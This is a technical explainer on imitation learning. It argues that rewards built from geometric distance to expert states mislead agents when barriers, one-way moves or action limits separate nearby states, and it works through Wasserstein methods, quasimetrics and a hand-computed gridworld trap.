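# Why distance-based imitation rewards fail when barriers or action constraints separate nearby states

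## How a reward is built from distance to expert states

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in a real or simulated environment, learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it, so nobody has to write down what counts as success. One family of methods uses the recordings to compute a reward that increases as the agent gets closer to a situation the expert was in. These methods usually measure closeness with a fixed geometric formula, such as Euclidean distance, that doesn't account for how the agent can move. Two situations on opposite sides of a wall can therefore count as close even if the route between them is long or doesn't exist.

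### The vocabulary

The usual model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The transition function represents the environment's dynamics, including the effects of walls, friction, momentum and a car's turning circle.

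A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in every state. A reward function assigns a number $r_t$ to each step $t$, and the return is the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return.

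In imitation learning, the agent has demonstrations instead of access to the task's reward function. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of an expert's states, sometimes with the actions too. An expert state is any state that appears in a demonstration, and all others are off-demonstration states.

The last term, occupancy, is how often a policy visits each state, with later steps discounted. It is defined as $\rho_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi)$, where the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the occupancies of all states add up to 1. If an agent starts in A, moves to B and stays there, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ its occupancy is 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B. An agent whose occupancy equals the expert's visits the same states as the expert, in the same discounted proportions.

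### Why anyone would reward closeness

Behavioural cloning, the obvious way to use a demonstration, trains a policy by supervised learning to output the expert's action in each expert state, and it needs no reward. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (Chiang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) points out that cloning overfits when there are few demonstrations. The paper addresses the case of exactly one demonstration, with examples such as a rare surgical procedure or a car with a burst tyre, where one recording may be all that exists. Errors also compound, because a slightly wrong action puts the agent in a state outside the demonstration, where the cloned policy has no training data and is likely to be wrong again. *Watch and Match* (Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) names this mismatch between the training states and the states the agent reaches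 as a frequent cause of cloning's failures on benchmarks.

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem in principle, because the agent practises in the environment and can learn to recover from its mistakes. But it needs a reward. Suppose the reward is 1 when the agent does what the expert did in an expert state, and 0 otherwise. On a small grid, the agent will eventually reach an expert state by chance, and the learning algorithm can pass the value of that state back to earlier ones. In a continuous space with many dimensions, this hardly ever happens, because one demonstration takes up no volume in the space, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Chiang and colleagues call it a set of measure zero. An agent that starts somewhere else may practise for a very long time without receiving any reward.

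A distance-based imitation reward rises as the agent's state gets closer to expert states. It therefore gives some indication of which of a poor early policy's attempts were better, even when a sparse task reward would be zero for all of them.

### Three formulas for distance

Suppose a state has two features, position in metres and speed in metres per second. The agent's state is $x = (3, 4)$ and the expert state is $y = (6, 8)$.

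Euclidean distance, also written L2, is the straight-line distance:

$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_k (x_k - y_k)^2} = \sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5.$$

The distance depends on the units. With position in centimetres, the position difference becomes 300 and the distance becomes about 300.03, so speed barely affects the result.

The standardised version divides each difference by $\sigma_k$, the standard deviation of that feature across the demonstrations. If position varies by 1 metre and speed by 4 metres per second, then

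$$d_\sigma(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{x_k - y_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2} = \sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} \approx 3.16,$$

and a change of units cancels out.

Cosine distance compares the directions of the two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$d_{\cos}(x,y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert} = 1 - \frac{18 + 32}{5 \times 10} = 0.$$

The cosine distance is zero because $y$ is twice $x$. For another expert state, $(4, 3)$, the cosine distance is $1 - 24/25 = 0.04$, while the Euclidean distance is only 1.41. So which expert state is nearer depends on the formula. The cosine ranking looks odd for raw position and speed. It makes more sense for feature vectors that a neural network computes from a camera image, where the vector's direction can hold most of the information.

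All three distances are geometric. They are computed from the coordinates or features of the two states, plus the spread of the demonstrations in the standardised version, and do not use the transition function $P$. They are also symmetric, so the distance from $x$ to $y$ equals the distance from $y$ to $x$.

### The simplest reward

The easiest way to turn a distance into a reward is to find the nearest expert state and take a decreasing function of the distance to it:

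$$r(s) = \exp\left(-\min_j d(s, s^e_j)\right),$$

where $s^e_j$ runs over the expert states. Put the expert states at positions 0, 4 and 7 on a line. An agent at 4 collects 1. At 5 it is one unit from the nearest expert state and collects 0.37, and at 2 it is two units away and collects 0.14. The exponential keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so that one wild excursion cannot swamp the learning algorithm. The price is a weak signal far out, since the rewards at distances 10 and 11 are both below 0.0001.

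This reward has a defect even without walls. An agent that moves to position 4 and stays there receives the maximum reward on every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying there gives a return of 100, which no other behaviour can beat. Having reached one expert state, the agent has no reason to visit 0 or 7. For the agent to reproduce a whole demonstration, the reward has to compare where the agent spends its time with where the expert did.

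### Matching whole trajectories

Comparing the occupancies of agent and expert requires a measure of how different two distributions are. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this measure the main design choice when imitation is framed as occupancy matching. Many methods use a divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same states. Early in training, however, the agent and expert may have no states in common. Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues (2023) observe in *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* that the widely used Kullback–Leibler divergence is then ill-defined, whereas the Wasserstein distance still measures how far apart the two distributions are.

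The Wasserstein distance is the least total cost of moving one distribution's mass onto another. The traditional picture has piles of earth and holes. Each of the agent's $T$ steps $x_i$ is a pile of mass $1/T$, each of the $D$ expert steps $y_j$ is a hole of capacity $1/D$, and a transport plan $\theta$ lists how much earth $\theta_{ij}$ goes from pile $i$ to hole $j$. In its primal form, the one that works directly with plans, the distance is

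$$W_1 = \min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{D} d(x_i, y_j)\,\theta_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j \theta_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}, \quad \sum_i \theta_{ij} = \frac{1}{D}, \quad \theta_{ij} \ge 0.$$

(An equivalent dual form replaces the plan with a scoring function, which some adversarial methods train as a neural network.) The distance $d$ between single states is called the ground metric. Optimal transport, the theory behind the formula, defines how to combine the values of $d$, but $d$ itself must be chosen separately.

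Keep the expert at 0, 4 and 7, and let the agent visit 1, then 5, then 2. With $d$ as ordinary distance on the line, the costs are:

| | expert at 0 | expert at 4 | expert at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent at 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| agent at 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| agent at 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Each agent state and each expert state has mass 1/3. The plan with the shortest total distance moves the agent's 1 to the expert's 0, 5 to 7 and 2 to 4. The distances add up to $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$, so the Wasserstein distance is $5/3$. The plan doesn't move 5 to 4, its closest expert state, because 2 would then have to move a distance of 5 to reach 7.

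We cannot know that the agent's 5 should be matched with the expert's 7 until the agent has also visited 2. The optimal plan, and any reward that depends on it, can therefore be computed only after the episode ends.

### Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning

*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (PWIL; Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) avoids the wait by not computing the optimal plan. It matches each agent step as it happens and never revises the match. The method works on state–action pairs, with a variant that uses only states.

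1. At the start of an episode, each of the $D$ expert pairs gets weight $1/D$.
2. The agent acts, and its new pair gets weight $1/T$. The cost $c$ of this step starts at zero.
3. The algorithm finds the nearest expert pair that still has weight left. It moves as much weight as it can, which is the smaller of the two weights, and adds that amount times the distance to $c$.
4. An expert pair with no weight left drops out until the next episode. If the agent's pair still has weight, the algorithm goes back to step 3.
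5. A decreasing function turns $c$ into a reward, the learning algorithm receives it, and the agent takes its next step.

When $T = D$, each agent step uses up one expert step. If the episode has two steps and the demonstration has four, each agent step uses up two expert steps.

In the line example, the greedy plan matches the agent's 1 to the expert's 0 and the agent's 5 to the expert's 4, each at distance 1. This leaves the expert's 7 for the agent's 2, at distance 5. The total distance is 7, compared with 5 for the optimal plan. Dadashi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a three-state case that has the same two totals. Because a greedy plan is a valid plan, its total cannot be lower than the Wasserstein distance. An agent that reduces the greedy total therefore reduces an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance.

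Allowing each expert step to be matched only once fixes the flaw in the nearest-state reward. An agent that stays at position 4 for three steps is matched first with 4 at distance 0, then with 7 at distance 3, and then with 0 at distance 4. This also makes the reward depend on history. Position 2 is matched at distance 2 if the agent visits it first, but at distance 5 if the agent visits it last, when only 7 remains.

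The reward for step $i$ is

$$r_i = \alpha \exp\left(-\frac{\beta\, T}{\sqrt{|S| + |A|}}\; c_i\right),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of state and action features. The two hyperparameters are $\alpha$, which sets the maximum reward, and $\beta$, which sets how fast the reward falls. Dadashi and colleagues tried 1, 5 and 10 for each and settled on 5 for both in all their locomotion tasks.

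The other factors set the scale. $T$ cancels the weight $1/T$ inside the cost, and the square root corrects for distances growing with the number of features. The ground metric is the standardised Euclidean distance on state and action together, so when $T = D$ the exponent is $-\beta$ times the root-mean-square deviation per feature, in units of the expert's standard deviation. The reward falls quickly as this deviation grows. An agent that is off by a fifth of a standard deviation on every feature gets $5e^{-1} \approx 1.84$ of a possible 5, and one that is off by a full standard deviation gets 0.03.

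Applying the exponential at each step also changes what the agent maximises. Suppose one two-step trajectory has (scaled) costs of 0 and 4, and another has costs of 1.5 and 1.5. The second has the lower total cost, 3 against 4, but its exponential rewards sum to only about 0.45, against 1.02 for the first. The agent therefore receives more reward for one perfect step and one terrible one than for two moderate ones. *FOCUS* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that such transformations preserve the ranking of single matches but may not preserve the ranking of whole trajectories.

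Dadashi and colleagues call defining a metric in a Markov decision process "non trivial". Their derivation assumes that a ground metric exists, and for locomotion they chose one by hand. Replacing standardised Euclidean distance with plain Euclidean distance hurt performance on every task but one. For a door-opening task where only video was available, they trained a network to align the frames of different demonstrations and used the Euclidean distance between its outputs.

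### ROT and FISH

Two robotics methods from New York University carried the idea over to camera images. Both wait until the episode is over and then compute a nearly optimal plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast iterative method that solves a slightly smoothed version of the transport problem. The reward for the agent's observation at time $t$ is minus its share of the transport cost,

$$r_t = -\sum_{t'} C_{t,t'}\,\theta^*_{t,t'},$$

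where $C_{t,t'}$ is the cost between the agent's observation at $t$ and the expert's at $t'$, and $\theta^*$ is the computed plan. (The main text of the FISH paper prints the formula without its minus sign; the appendix has it.) The appendices of both papers allow Euclidean or cosine distance for $C$ and then choose cosine distance, on features that a neural network computes from the images.

*Watch and Match* introduces Regularized Optimal Transport (ROT), which starts from a behaviourally cloned policy and improves it with the transport reward. An extra term in the objective keeps the policy close to the expert's actions. The term's weight is the fraction of sampled states in which the agent's value estimate is higher for the cloned policy's action than for the current policy's, so the weight falls as the agent improves on the clone.

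*Teach a Robot to FISH* (Haldar, Pari and colleagues, 2023) presents FISH, a method designed for less than a minute of demonstrations. FISH starts with a weak base policy that either replays the expert's actions or looks up the most similar recorded image. It keeps this policy fixed and uses reinforcement learning, for at most twenty minutes, to train only a correction to it. The image encoder also stays fixed, because otherwise the distances, and therefore the rewards, would shift during training.

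A criticism of PWIL may not fully apply to ROT and FISH. Chiang and colleagues use a Euclidean reward to represent all three methods, but only PWIL uses a Euclidean ground metric. ROT and FISH also never rely on the distance reward alone, because a policy copied from the expert's behaviour guides the agent from the start.

### The choice of ground metric, and current methods

Chang and colleagues give some idea of how much the ground metric matters. Their method, OOPS, compares pairs of consecutive states using the square root of the Euclidean distance, which reduces the influence of large gaps. Replacing this with plain Euclidean distance lowered the final score on a simulated humanoid by about 23 percent, and cosine distance lowered it by about 35 percent. On a one-legged hopper, cosine distance made practically no difference. All three are geometric distances, so the comparison shows only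 that the formula matters even within that class.

Such rewards are still in use. In *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) teach a simulated humanoid robot to walk from a short clip of human motion. One of their baselines derives directly from the rewards above. It averages the expert frames that the transport plan matches with the robot's recent motion, and its reward is an exponential of minus the squared distance to that average. Their own method uses a network's score for each motion as the reward, but the network's training targets still come from a transport problem whose ground cost is squared Euclidean distance on standardised features.

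FOCUS stays closer to the original method. It cuts the agent's behaviour into short windows and compares each window with several randomly drawn segments of the demonstrations. One variant uses Euclidean ground cost on normalised pairs of consecutive states, with $\exp(-\text{cost})$ as the reward; another uses cosine cost with a logarithmic transformation. Cândido Ramos and colleagues recognise that a randomly drawn segment may be "locally unreachable" from where the agent is. They therefore weight each segment by $\exp(-\ell/0.5)$, where $\ell$ is its transport cost, so that low-cost matches dominate.

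This weighting works if the unreachable segment is far away in feature space, as it often will be when the agent is at a different point in its stride. But a segment that is close in coordinates and still unreachable would get one of the largest weights. FOCUS uses the environment dynamics in its policy update, where gradients pass through the simulator, but not in its ground cost. Its four test tasks are all periodic locomotion, and none has a wall that an expert must walk around.

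## Close in space and close in actions

A wall matters to an agent because of the extra actions it takes to get round it, so the natural distance to set against the geometric formulas is one that counts actions. Durugkar, Tec and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, build one from first arrivals. Let $T(g \mid \pi, s)$ be the first time step at which an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ is in state $g$. Its expected value is the distance from $s$ to $g$ under that policy. The step distance is the same quantity for the policy that gets there fastest:

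$$d^*(s,g) = \min_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[T(g \mid \pi, s)\right].$$

It is zero when $s = g$. Otherwise it is one action plus the expected step distance from wherever that action leads:

$$d^*(s,g) = 1 + \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, d^*(s',g).$$

The transition function $P$, which is missing from all the geometric formulas, is what makes this distance sensitive to walls.

Reachability is a weaker notion than step distance. A state $g$ is reachable from $s$ if some policy has a nonzero chance of getting there. Chiang and colleagues use a one-step version, which equals 1 if some action $a$ has $P(g \mid s,a) > 0$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the only useful action in $s$ leads to $g$ one time in ten and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Then $g$ is reachable in one step, but the step distance is 10. If each failure instead drops the agent into a pit with no exit, $g$ is still reachable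 in one step, but its step distance is infinite because the average includes the attempts that never reach $g$. When actions are deterministic, a state is reachable exactly when its step distance is finite.

### From metric to quasimetric

A mathematical metric has three properties. The distance between two points is zero exactly when they are the same point, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, $d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$, so going from $x$ to $z$ through $y$ is never shorter than going directly.

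Step distance keeps the zero property, since getting to any other state takes at least one action. It also keeps the triangle inequality. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, explain that going from $x$ to $z$ through $y$ is one plan for reaching $z$, so the best plan is at least as good. The argument also holds in stochastic environments.

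Step distance can be asymmetric. Suppose three rooms have one-way doors from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. Going from A to B takes one action, but going back takes two. Step distance can also be infinite. If someone locks the door from C to A, there is no way back from B to A, though going from A to B still takes one action.

A quasimetric is a metric without the symmetry requirement. Durugkar and colleagues allow infinite values, which are necessary for step distance. Wang and colleagues require finite values but allow two different states to be at distance zero, because they measure distance by cost and an action may have zero cost. They also prove that every quasimetric in their sense is the optimal cost function of some Markov decision process, so optimal costs can be asymmetric to any degree.

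Taking the minimum over policies matters here. Durugkar and colleagues call their distance under a given policy a quasimetric, but Wang and colleagues warn that the cost under a given policy may not be one. For example, a policy that receives its goal as an input might take one step from A to B when the goal is B, and one step from B to C when the goal is C, but wander for ten steps from A to C when the goal is C. This violates the triangle inequality, which a quasimetric must satisfy. It can't happen if the policy ignores the goal, because an agent passing through B then continues exactly as if it had started there.

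### Barriers, one-way moves and limits on action

*Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) explains that reaching a goal may take a long detour because an obstacle blocks the direct path or because the available controls don't let the agent move straight towards it. Geometric distance and step distance can also differ when some moves work in only one direction.

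Barriers are the simplest case. Two cells on either side of a wall are one unit apart in coordinates, but the number of steps between them depends on how far away the end of the wall is. Durugkar and colleagues use such a grid to show that coordinate distance can underestimate the number of steps between two states. It can also overestimate that number. On a grid ten cells wide whose left and right edges connect, the two outermost columns are nine units apart in coordinates but only one step apart.

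An agent may be able to drop from a ledge in one action but have no way to climb back up, yet a geometric formula gives the same distance in both directions. Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters on MountainCar, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must build up speed to get over a hill. They divided position and velocity into 160 bins each so they could compute the true distances, then trained a quasimetric and a symmetric Euclidean distance with the same objective. Only the quasimetric recovered the true distances accurately.

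Limits on how fast an agent can change its motion can also separate nearby states, even without a wall or ledge. For example, a puck might be able to change its velocity by at most 1 per step, after which its position changes by the new velocity. If the expert state is position 0 at velocity 0, a puck at rest at position 3 and a puck at position 0 with velocity 3 are both at a Euclidean distance of 3 from it. The first puck reaches the expert state in four steps, with velocities $-1, -1, -1, 0$. The second needs seven, with velocities $2, 1, 0, -1, -1, -1, 0$, because it overshoots and has to come back.

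Limits on direction have the same effect. Yamada and colleagues give the example of an object that can turn and move forwards or backwards, but not sideways. To shift sideways, it turns a little, drives forward, turns back and reverses. If each of the four moves lasts for a time $\Delta t$, the object ends up with its old heading, displaced sideways by only $(\Delta t)^2$. At full speed, moving forward by 0.01 takes 0.01 units of time, while moving sideways by 0.01 with this manoeuvre takes 0.4, which is forty times as long. For a displacement of 0.0001, it takes four hundred times as long. With this manoeuvre, the geometric distance therefore becomes more misleading as the two states get closer, which is a problem for a reward meant to guide the agent over the last short distance.

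Better features can help with a barrier. Numbering the cells along the corridor, instead of using map coordinates, gives the two sides of the wall numbers that are far apart. Chiang and colleagues concede this but add that finding such features may require knowledge of the particular environment. No choice of features helps with the ledge, because if $f$ turns states into features, the Euclidean distance from $f(x)$ to $f(y)$ still equals the distance from $f(y)$ to $f(x)$.

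### What cosine distance leaves out

Cosine distance ignores vector length, which is a problem even in a field with no barriers. The positions $(1,1)$ and $(6,6)$ are 7.07 units apart, but the cosine distance between them is 0. It is also 0 between velocities of 5 and 30 metres per second in the same direction. Cosine distance is therefore not a true metric, because a metric is zero only between identical points.

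Cosine distance also depends on where the origin is. Relative to the point $(3,3)$, the same two positions have coordinates $(-2,-2)$ and $(3,3)$. These vectors point in opposite directions, so their cosine distance is 2, the largest possible value, while the Euclidean distance is still 7.07. Cosine distance is undefined at the origin because the formula divides by zero, so it can't compare velocities when an agent stands still.

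Cosine distance also violates the triangle inequality. The vector $(1,1)$ is at cosine distance 0.29 from both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but those two are at distance 1 from each other. Cosine distance therefore lacks both properties that step distance has, although it is symmetric and step distance may not be.

With cosine distance, trajectory matching can fail to stop an agent from standing still, as it was supposed to. Suppose the expert walks along the diagonal from $(1,1)$ to $(6,6)$. An agent that never leaves $(1,1)$ is at cosine distance 0 from every expert state, so the transport cost is zero, even though each expert state can be matched to only its own share of the agent's steps.

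The problems with cosine distance on raw coordinates don't necessarily carry over to learned image features. If the encoder scales every feature vector to length 1, cosine distance equals half the squared Euclidean distance, so only identical vectors are at distance zero. Without that scaling, the encoder may give parallel vectors to two situations that differ in ways that matter for the task. Whether it does depends on the encoder and can't be determined from arithmetic on raw coordinates.

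### Sparse rewards and rewards that ignore order

An agent can fail to imitate for reasons unrelated to the gap between geometric and step distance. The most familiar is a sparse reward, which is zero in every state outside the demonstration. This reward never ranks a cell behind a wall above a cell on the open route, and on a small grid the agent can make up for the lack of signal with more practice. With a misleading distance reward, more practice can make the agent better at reaching the wrong place. In the gridworld of Chiang and colleagues, the agent with the sparse reward learned slowly, while the agent with the Euclidean reward tended to get stuck behind a barrier.

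A reward can also ignore the order of the expert's states. The expert in the earlier example visits positions 0, 4 and 7 on a line. An agent that visits 7, 4 and 0 has a Wasserstein distance of zero from the expert, because the transport plan doesn't account for time. Using step distance instead of geometric distance would give the same result, since both are zero between identical states.

One repair is dynamic time warping (DTW), which matches two sequences in order but lets either one pause. It must match the first state with the first and the last with the last, so the reversed agent's total distance is now $7 + 0 + 7 = 14$. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) points out that DTW doesn't limit how many of the agent's steps it matches with one expert state, so the agent can wait at an intermediate point for most of the episode and still earn a high reward.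 On the line, which has no wall, an agent that goes from 0 to 4 and stays there for a hundred steps has a total distance of only 3, because the distance between 4 and 7 is counted once.

### When the learner cannot do what the expert did

Step distance depends on the agent, because $P$ describes what that agent's actions do. In the examples so far, the expert and the learner move under the same rules, so the wall blocks both. If their rules differ, the learner may be unable to reach even the states on the expert's path.

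Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study the case where only the transition function differs between expert and learner. One example is a self-driving car whose gear transmission behaves slightly differently from the recorded car's. In their experiments, they halved gravity, doubled the robot's density or tripled the friction in its joints, then trained simulated robots from a single demonstration. One baseline trained a network to distinguish the learner's states from the expert's, and rewarded the learner for states the network classified as the expert's. On a running robot called Half-Cheetah, this baseline scored 5974 with matching dynamics and 923 at double density. It uses no fixed distance formula, so geometric distance can't explain the drop. Gangwani and Peng's own method fell only from 5240 to 3975. It stores the learner's trajectories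 that come closest to the expert's states and has the learner imitate them, which guarantees that the learner can carry out what it copies.

*State Alignment-Based Imitation Learning* (Liu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) describes a slow robot that learns from a fast one how to get through a maze. The slow robot can't copy the fast one's actions, but it can still learn from its path. The paper's method, SAIL, therefore compares only states. It combines a Wasserstein reward with a network that proposes the next state to aim for, including when the robot has strayed from the path. In six tests with simulated ants and swimmers whose weight or body shape differed from the expert's, SAIL was the most stable method, while behavioural cloning failed to get two of the ants moving. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the Wasserstein reward can hardly distinguish an expert that completes 100 cycles of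 a movement from a learner that completes 10 in the same time.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies competent people who control a robot through a restrictive interface, so their demonstrations reach the goal inefficiently. The robot may have a much shorter route available, and staying close to the expert's states would keep it from taking that route.

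Yeh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Constrained Imitation Learning*, give the problem of the weaker learner a formal statement. In each state $s$ the learner may use only a feasible set of actions $\mathcal{C}(s)$, during training as well as afterwards, while the expert who made the demonstrations had no such limit. The learner generally can't match the expert's occupancy, so the aim becomes a state sequence as similar to the expert's as possible:

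$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi_{\mathcal{C}}} \mathbb{E}\left[d(\sigma(\tau), \sigma(\tau_e))\right].$$

Here $\Pi_{\mathcal{C}}$ contains the policies that respect the limits, and $\sigma$ extracts the states from the learner's trajectory $\tau$ and the expert's trajectory $\tau_e$. Training an ordinary imitator and replacing each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one can fail, because small action errors add up to large position errors. In a maze, a cloned policy corrected this way turned left too late and strayed from the expert's path.

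Yeh and colleagues' method, DTWIL, rewrites the demonstrations before the learner imitates them. At each step, it uses a learned dynamics model to simulate many short sequences of permitted actions. It picks the sequence whose states have the smallest DTW distance to the next stretch of the demonstration, carries out the first action and plans again. The learner then clones the resulting trajectories, which may take more steps than the expert's. DTW compares states by Euclidean distance, and the planner accounts for the dynamics, so a method can handle constrained actions while still measuring closeness geometrically.

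The test covered eight tasks with three random seeds each, and the methods that trained by acting in the environment had 50,000 steps to do so. DTWIL had the lowest DTW distance to the expert in all eight tasks, but it was designed to reduce that distance. Task scores are a more independent check, and DTWIL's were good but less consistent. It beat the eight main competitors in four tasks, tied with one of them in a fifth, and trailed in three, though in two of those the gap was smaller than the spread between seeds. In a maze where each action was limited to a tenth of its normal range, DTWIL scored 0.77, compared with 0.61 for behavioural cloning and 0.45 for SAIL, the best of the eight main competitors.

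SAIL's DTW distance was the second lowest in all six tasks without a maze but the highest in both maze tasks. SAIL trains its Wasserstein reward with a limit on the gradient of the scoring function, and Durugkar and colleagues explain that this kind of limit corresponds to a Euclidean ground metric. The pattern could arise because Euclidean distance ignores the maze walls. But Yeh and colleagues did not test what caused it, and the maze tasks also differ from the others because the agent must reach a goal from random starting points.

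## A gridworld where the agent stays behind the wall

Chiang and colleagues built a small gridworld in which only the reward changes, while the environment, the demonstration and the learning algorithm stay the same. Benchmark comparisons like those of Yeh and colleagues can't isolate the effect of a distance formula, because the methods they compare also differ in many other respects.

The single demonstration is a path from the expert's starting cell to a goal cell. Barriers block some moves between neighbouring cells, and some of them separate the goal from the cells above it. The agents learn with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate the return from each action. The critic's estimates pass the value of a reward back to earlier cells. Training episodes start in cells drawn uniformly from the grid, so the agents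 also practise in states outside the demonstration.

Chiang and colleagues compared three rewards. The basic sparse reward is given for taking the expert's action in an expert state. The L2 reward depends on the Euclidean distance between the agent's state–action pair and the expert's. Their own method, TDIL, extends the sparse reward to moves that bring the agent back towards the demonstration along routes the barriers allow.

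Every agent started in the bottom-left corner and had at most 50 steps to reach the goal. The agent with the TDIL reward learned fastest, and the agent with the basic reward needed more training. The agent with the L2 reward tended to get stuck in the cells above the goal, on the wrong side of the barriers. Chiang and colleagues attribute this to the distance formula, since those cells are close to the demonstration in Euclidean distance but many permitted moves away from it.

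A lack of reward signal can't explain the result, because the L2 reward covers far more of the grid than the basic reward does. But this is a single grid, designed to illustrate the problem, and Chiang and colleagues report the step counts only as curves. They also describe the L2 reward in words, without a formula or a discount factor, so we can't calculate the return from staying above the goal or tell whether another policy had a higher return. A better learning algorithm would help only if the agent missed such a policy.

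### A wall of adjustable height

The returns can be worked out by hand in a simpler grid, which Chiang and colleagues did not test. It has four columns, numbered 0 to 3, and rows numbered from 0 at the bottom. A wall between columns 0 and 1 blocks direct moves between them in rows 0 to $m-1$ and leaves row $m$ open. The expert walks along the bottom row from $(3,0)$ through $(2,0)$ to the goal at $(1,0)$.

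The agent starts at $(0,0)$, just across the wall from the goal. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. It then receives a reward of $\exp(-d)$, where $d$ is the Euclidean distance from its new position to the nearest expert state, or from the same position if it stayed. The episode never ends.

The agent's starting cell is at distance 1 from the goal, so staying there earns $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ per step. To reach the goal, the agent has to climb $m$ cells, cross to column 1 and come down $m$ cells, which takes $2m+1$ steps. For a wall of six cells and a discount factor of 0.9, the detour looks like this:

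| Step | Cell entered | Distance to nearest expert state | Reward | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,1) | 1.41 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| 2 | (0,2) | 2.24 | 0.107 | 0.096 |
| 3 | (0,3) | 3.16 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| 4 | (0,4) | 4.12 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| 5 | (0,5) | 5.10 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 6 | (0,6) | 6.08 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 7 | (1,6) | 6.00 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 8 | (1,5) | 5.00 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
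| 9 | (1,4) | 4.00 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| 10 | (1,3) | 3.00 | 0.050 | 0.019 |
| 11 | (1,2) | 2.00 | 0.135 | 0.047 |
| 12 | (1,1) | 1.00 | 0.368 | 0.115 |
| 13 and after | (1,0) | 0.00 | 1 per step | 2.824 |

The detour returns 3.41 in total. Staying at $(0,0)$ returns $0.368/(1-0.9) = 3.68$, so staying is better.

An agent that never crosses can't earn more than 3.68, because no cell in column 0 is closer to an expert state than $(0,0)$. An agent that waits before taking the detour earns a weighted average of 3.68 and 3.41, which is less than 3.68. Staying behind the wall is therefore optimal under this reward, and a perfect learning algorithm with unlimited practice would learn to do it. The cell $(0,0)$ is a trapping state, meaning that a reward-seeking agent stays there although it has not reached the expert's path.

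Lowering the wall by one cell reverses the result. With $m = 5$ the detour takes 11 steps and returns 4.11, while staying still returns 3.68. Most of the change comes from reaching the goal two steps earlier, which raises the discounted value of the rewards there from 2.82 to 3.49.

### The condition for a trap

Taking the detour has a cost and a benefit. On the way, the agent gives up the reward it could have had by staying. After it arrives, it earns more per step than before. Let $r_0$ be the reward per step for staying, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$ of the detour, and $L$ the step at which the agent enters the expert state, where the reward is 1 from then on. Staying is better than the detour when

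$$\sum_{t=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{t-1}(r_0 - r_t) \;>\; \frac{\gamma^{L-1}}{1-\gamma}\,(1 - r_0).$$

The left side is the discounted reward the agent gives up on the way, and the right side is the discounted extra reward after arrival. With the six-cell wall and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gives up 2.05 and gains 1.79. With the five-cell wall, it gives up 1.77 and gains 2.20.

A wall therefore traps the agent only if the way round passes through states with a lower reward than the agent's current state, and this stretch lasts long enough to outweigh the gain at the end. If the reward never falls below $r_0$ on the detour, the left side is zero or negative and the detour always has a higher return than staying.

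How long is long enough depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Lowest wall for which staying is best | Length of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 cells | 9 steps |
| 0.9 | 6 cells | 13 steps |
| 0.95 | 11 cells | 23 steps |
| 0.99 | 51 cells | 103 steps |

A simple approximation explains these numbers. The rewards in the middle of a long detour are close to zero. If we ignore the rewards on the way altogether, staying wins when $r_0 > \gamma^{L-1}$. Since $r_0 = e^{-d}$, this is the same as

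$$L - 1 > \frac{d}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

For $d = 1$, the right side is 9.5 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 99.5 when $\gamma = 0.99$. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the right side is roughly $d/(1-\gamma)$, so a state is a trap under this reward if its step distance is more than about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times its geometric distance. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a state one unit from the demonstration is a trap only if the way round takes about a hundred steps or more. That is a very long detour in a gridworld, but a simulated robot may take hundreds of small steps to cross a room.

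An episode limit has a similar effect to a discount. If the agent has 50 steps and no discounting, staying is best for any wall of 17 cells or more, because the agent arrives with too few steps left to make up the reward it lost on the way.

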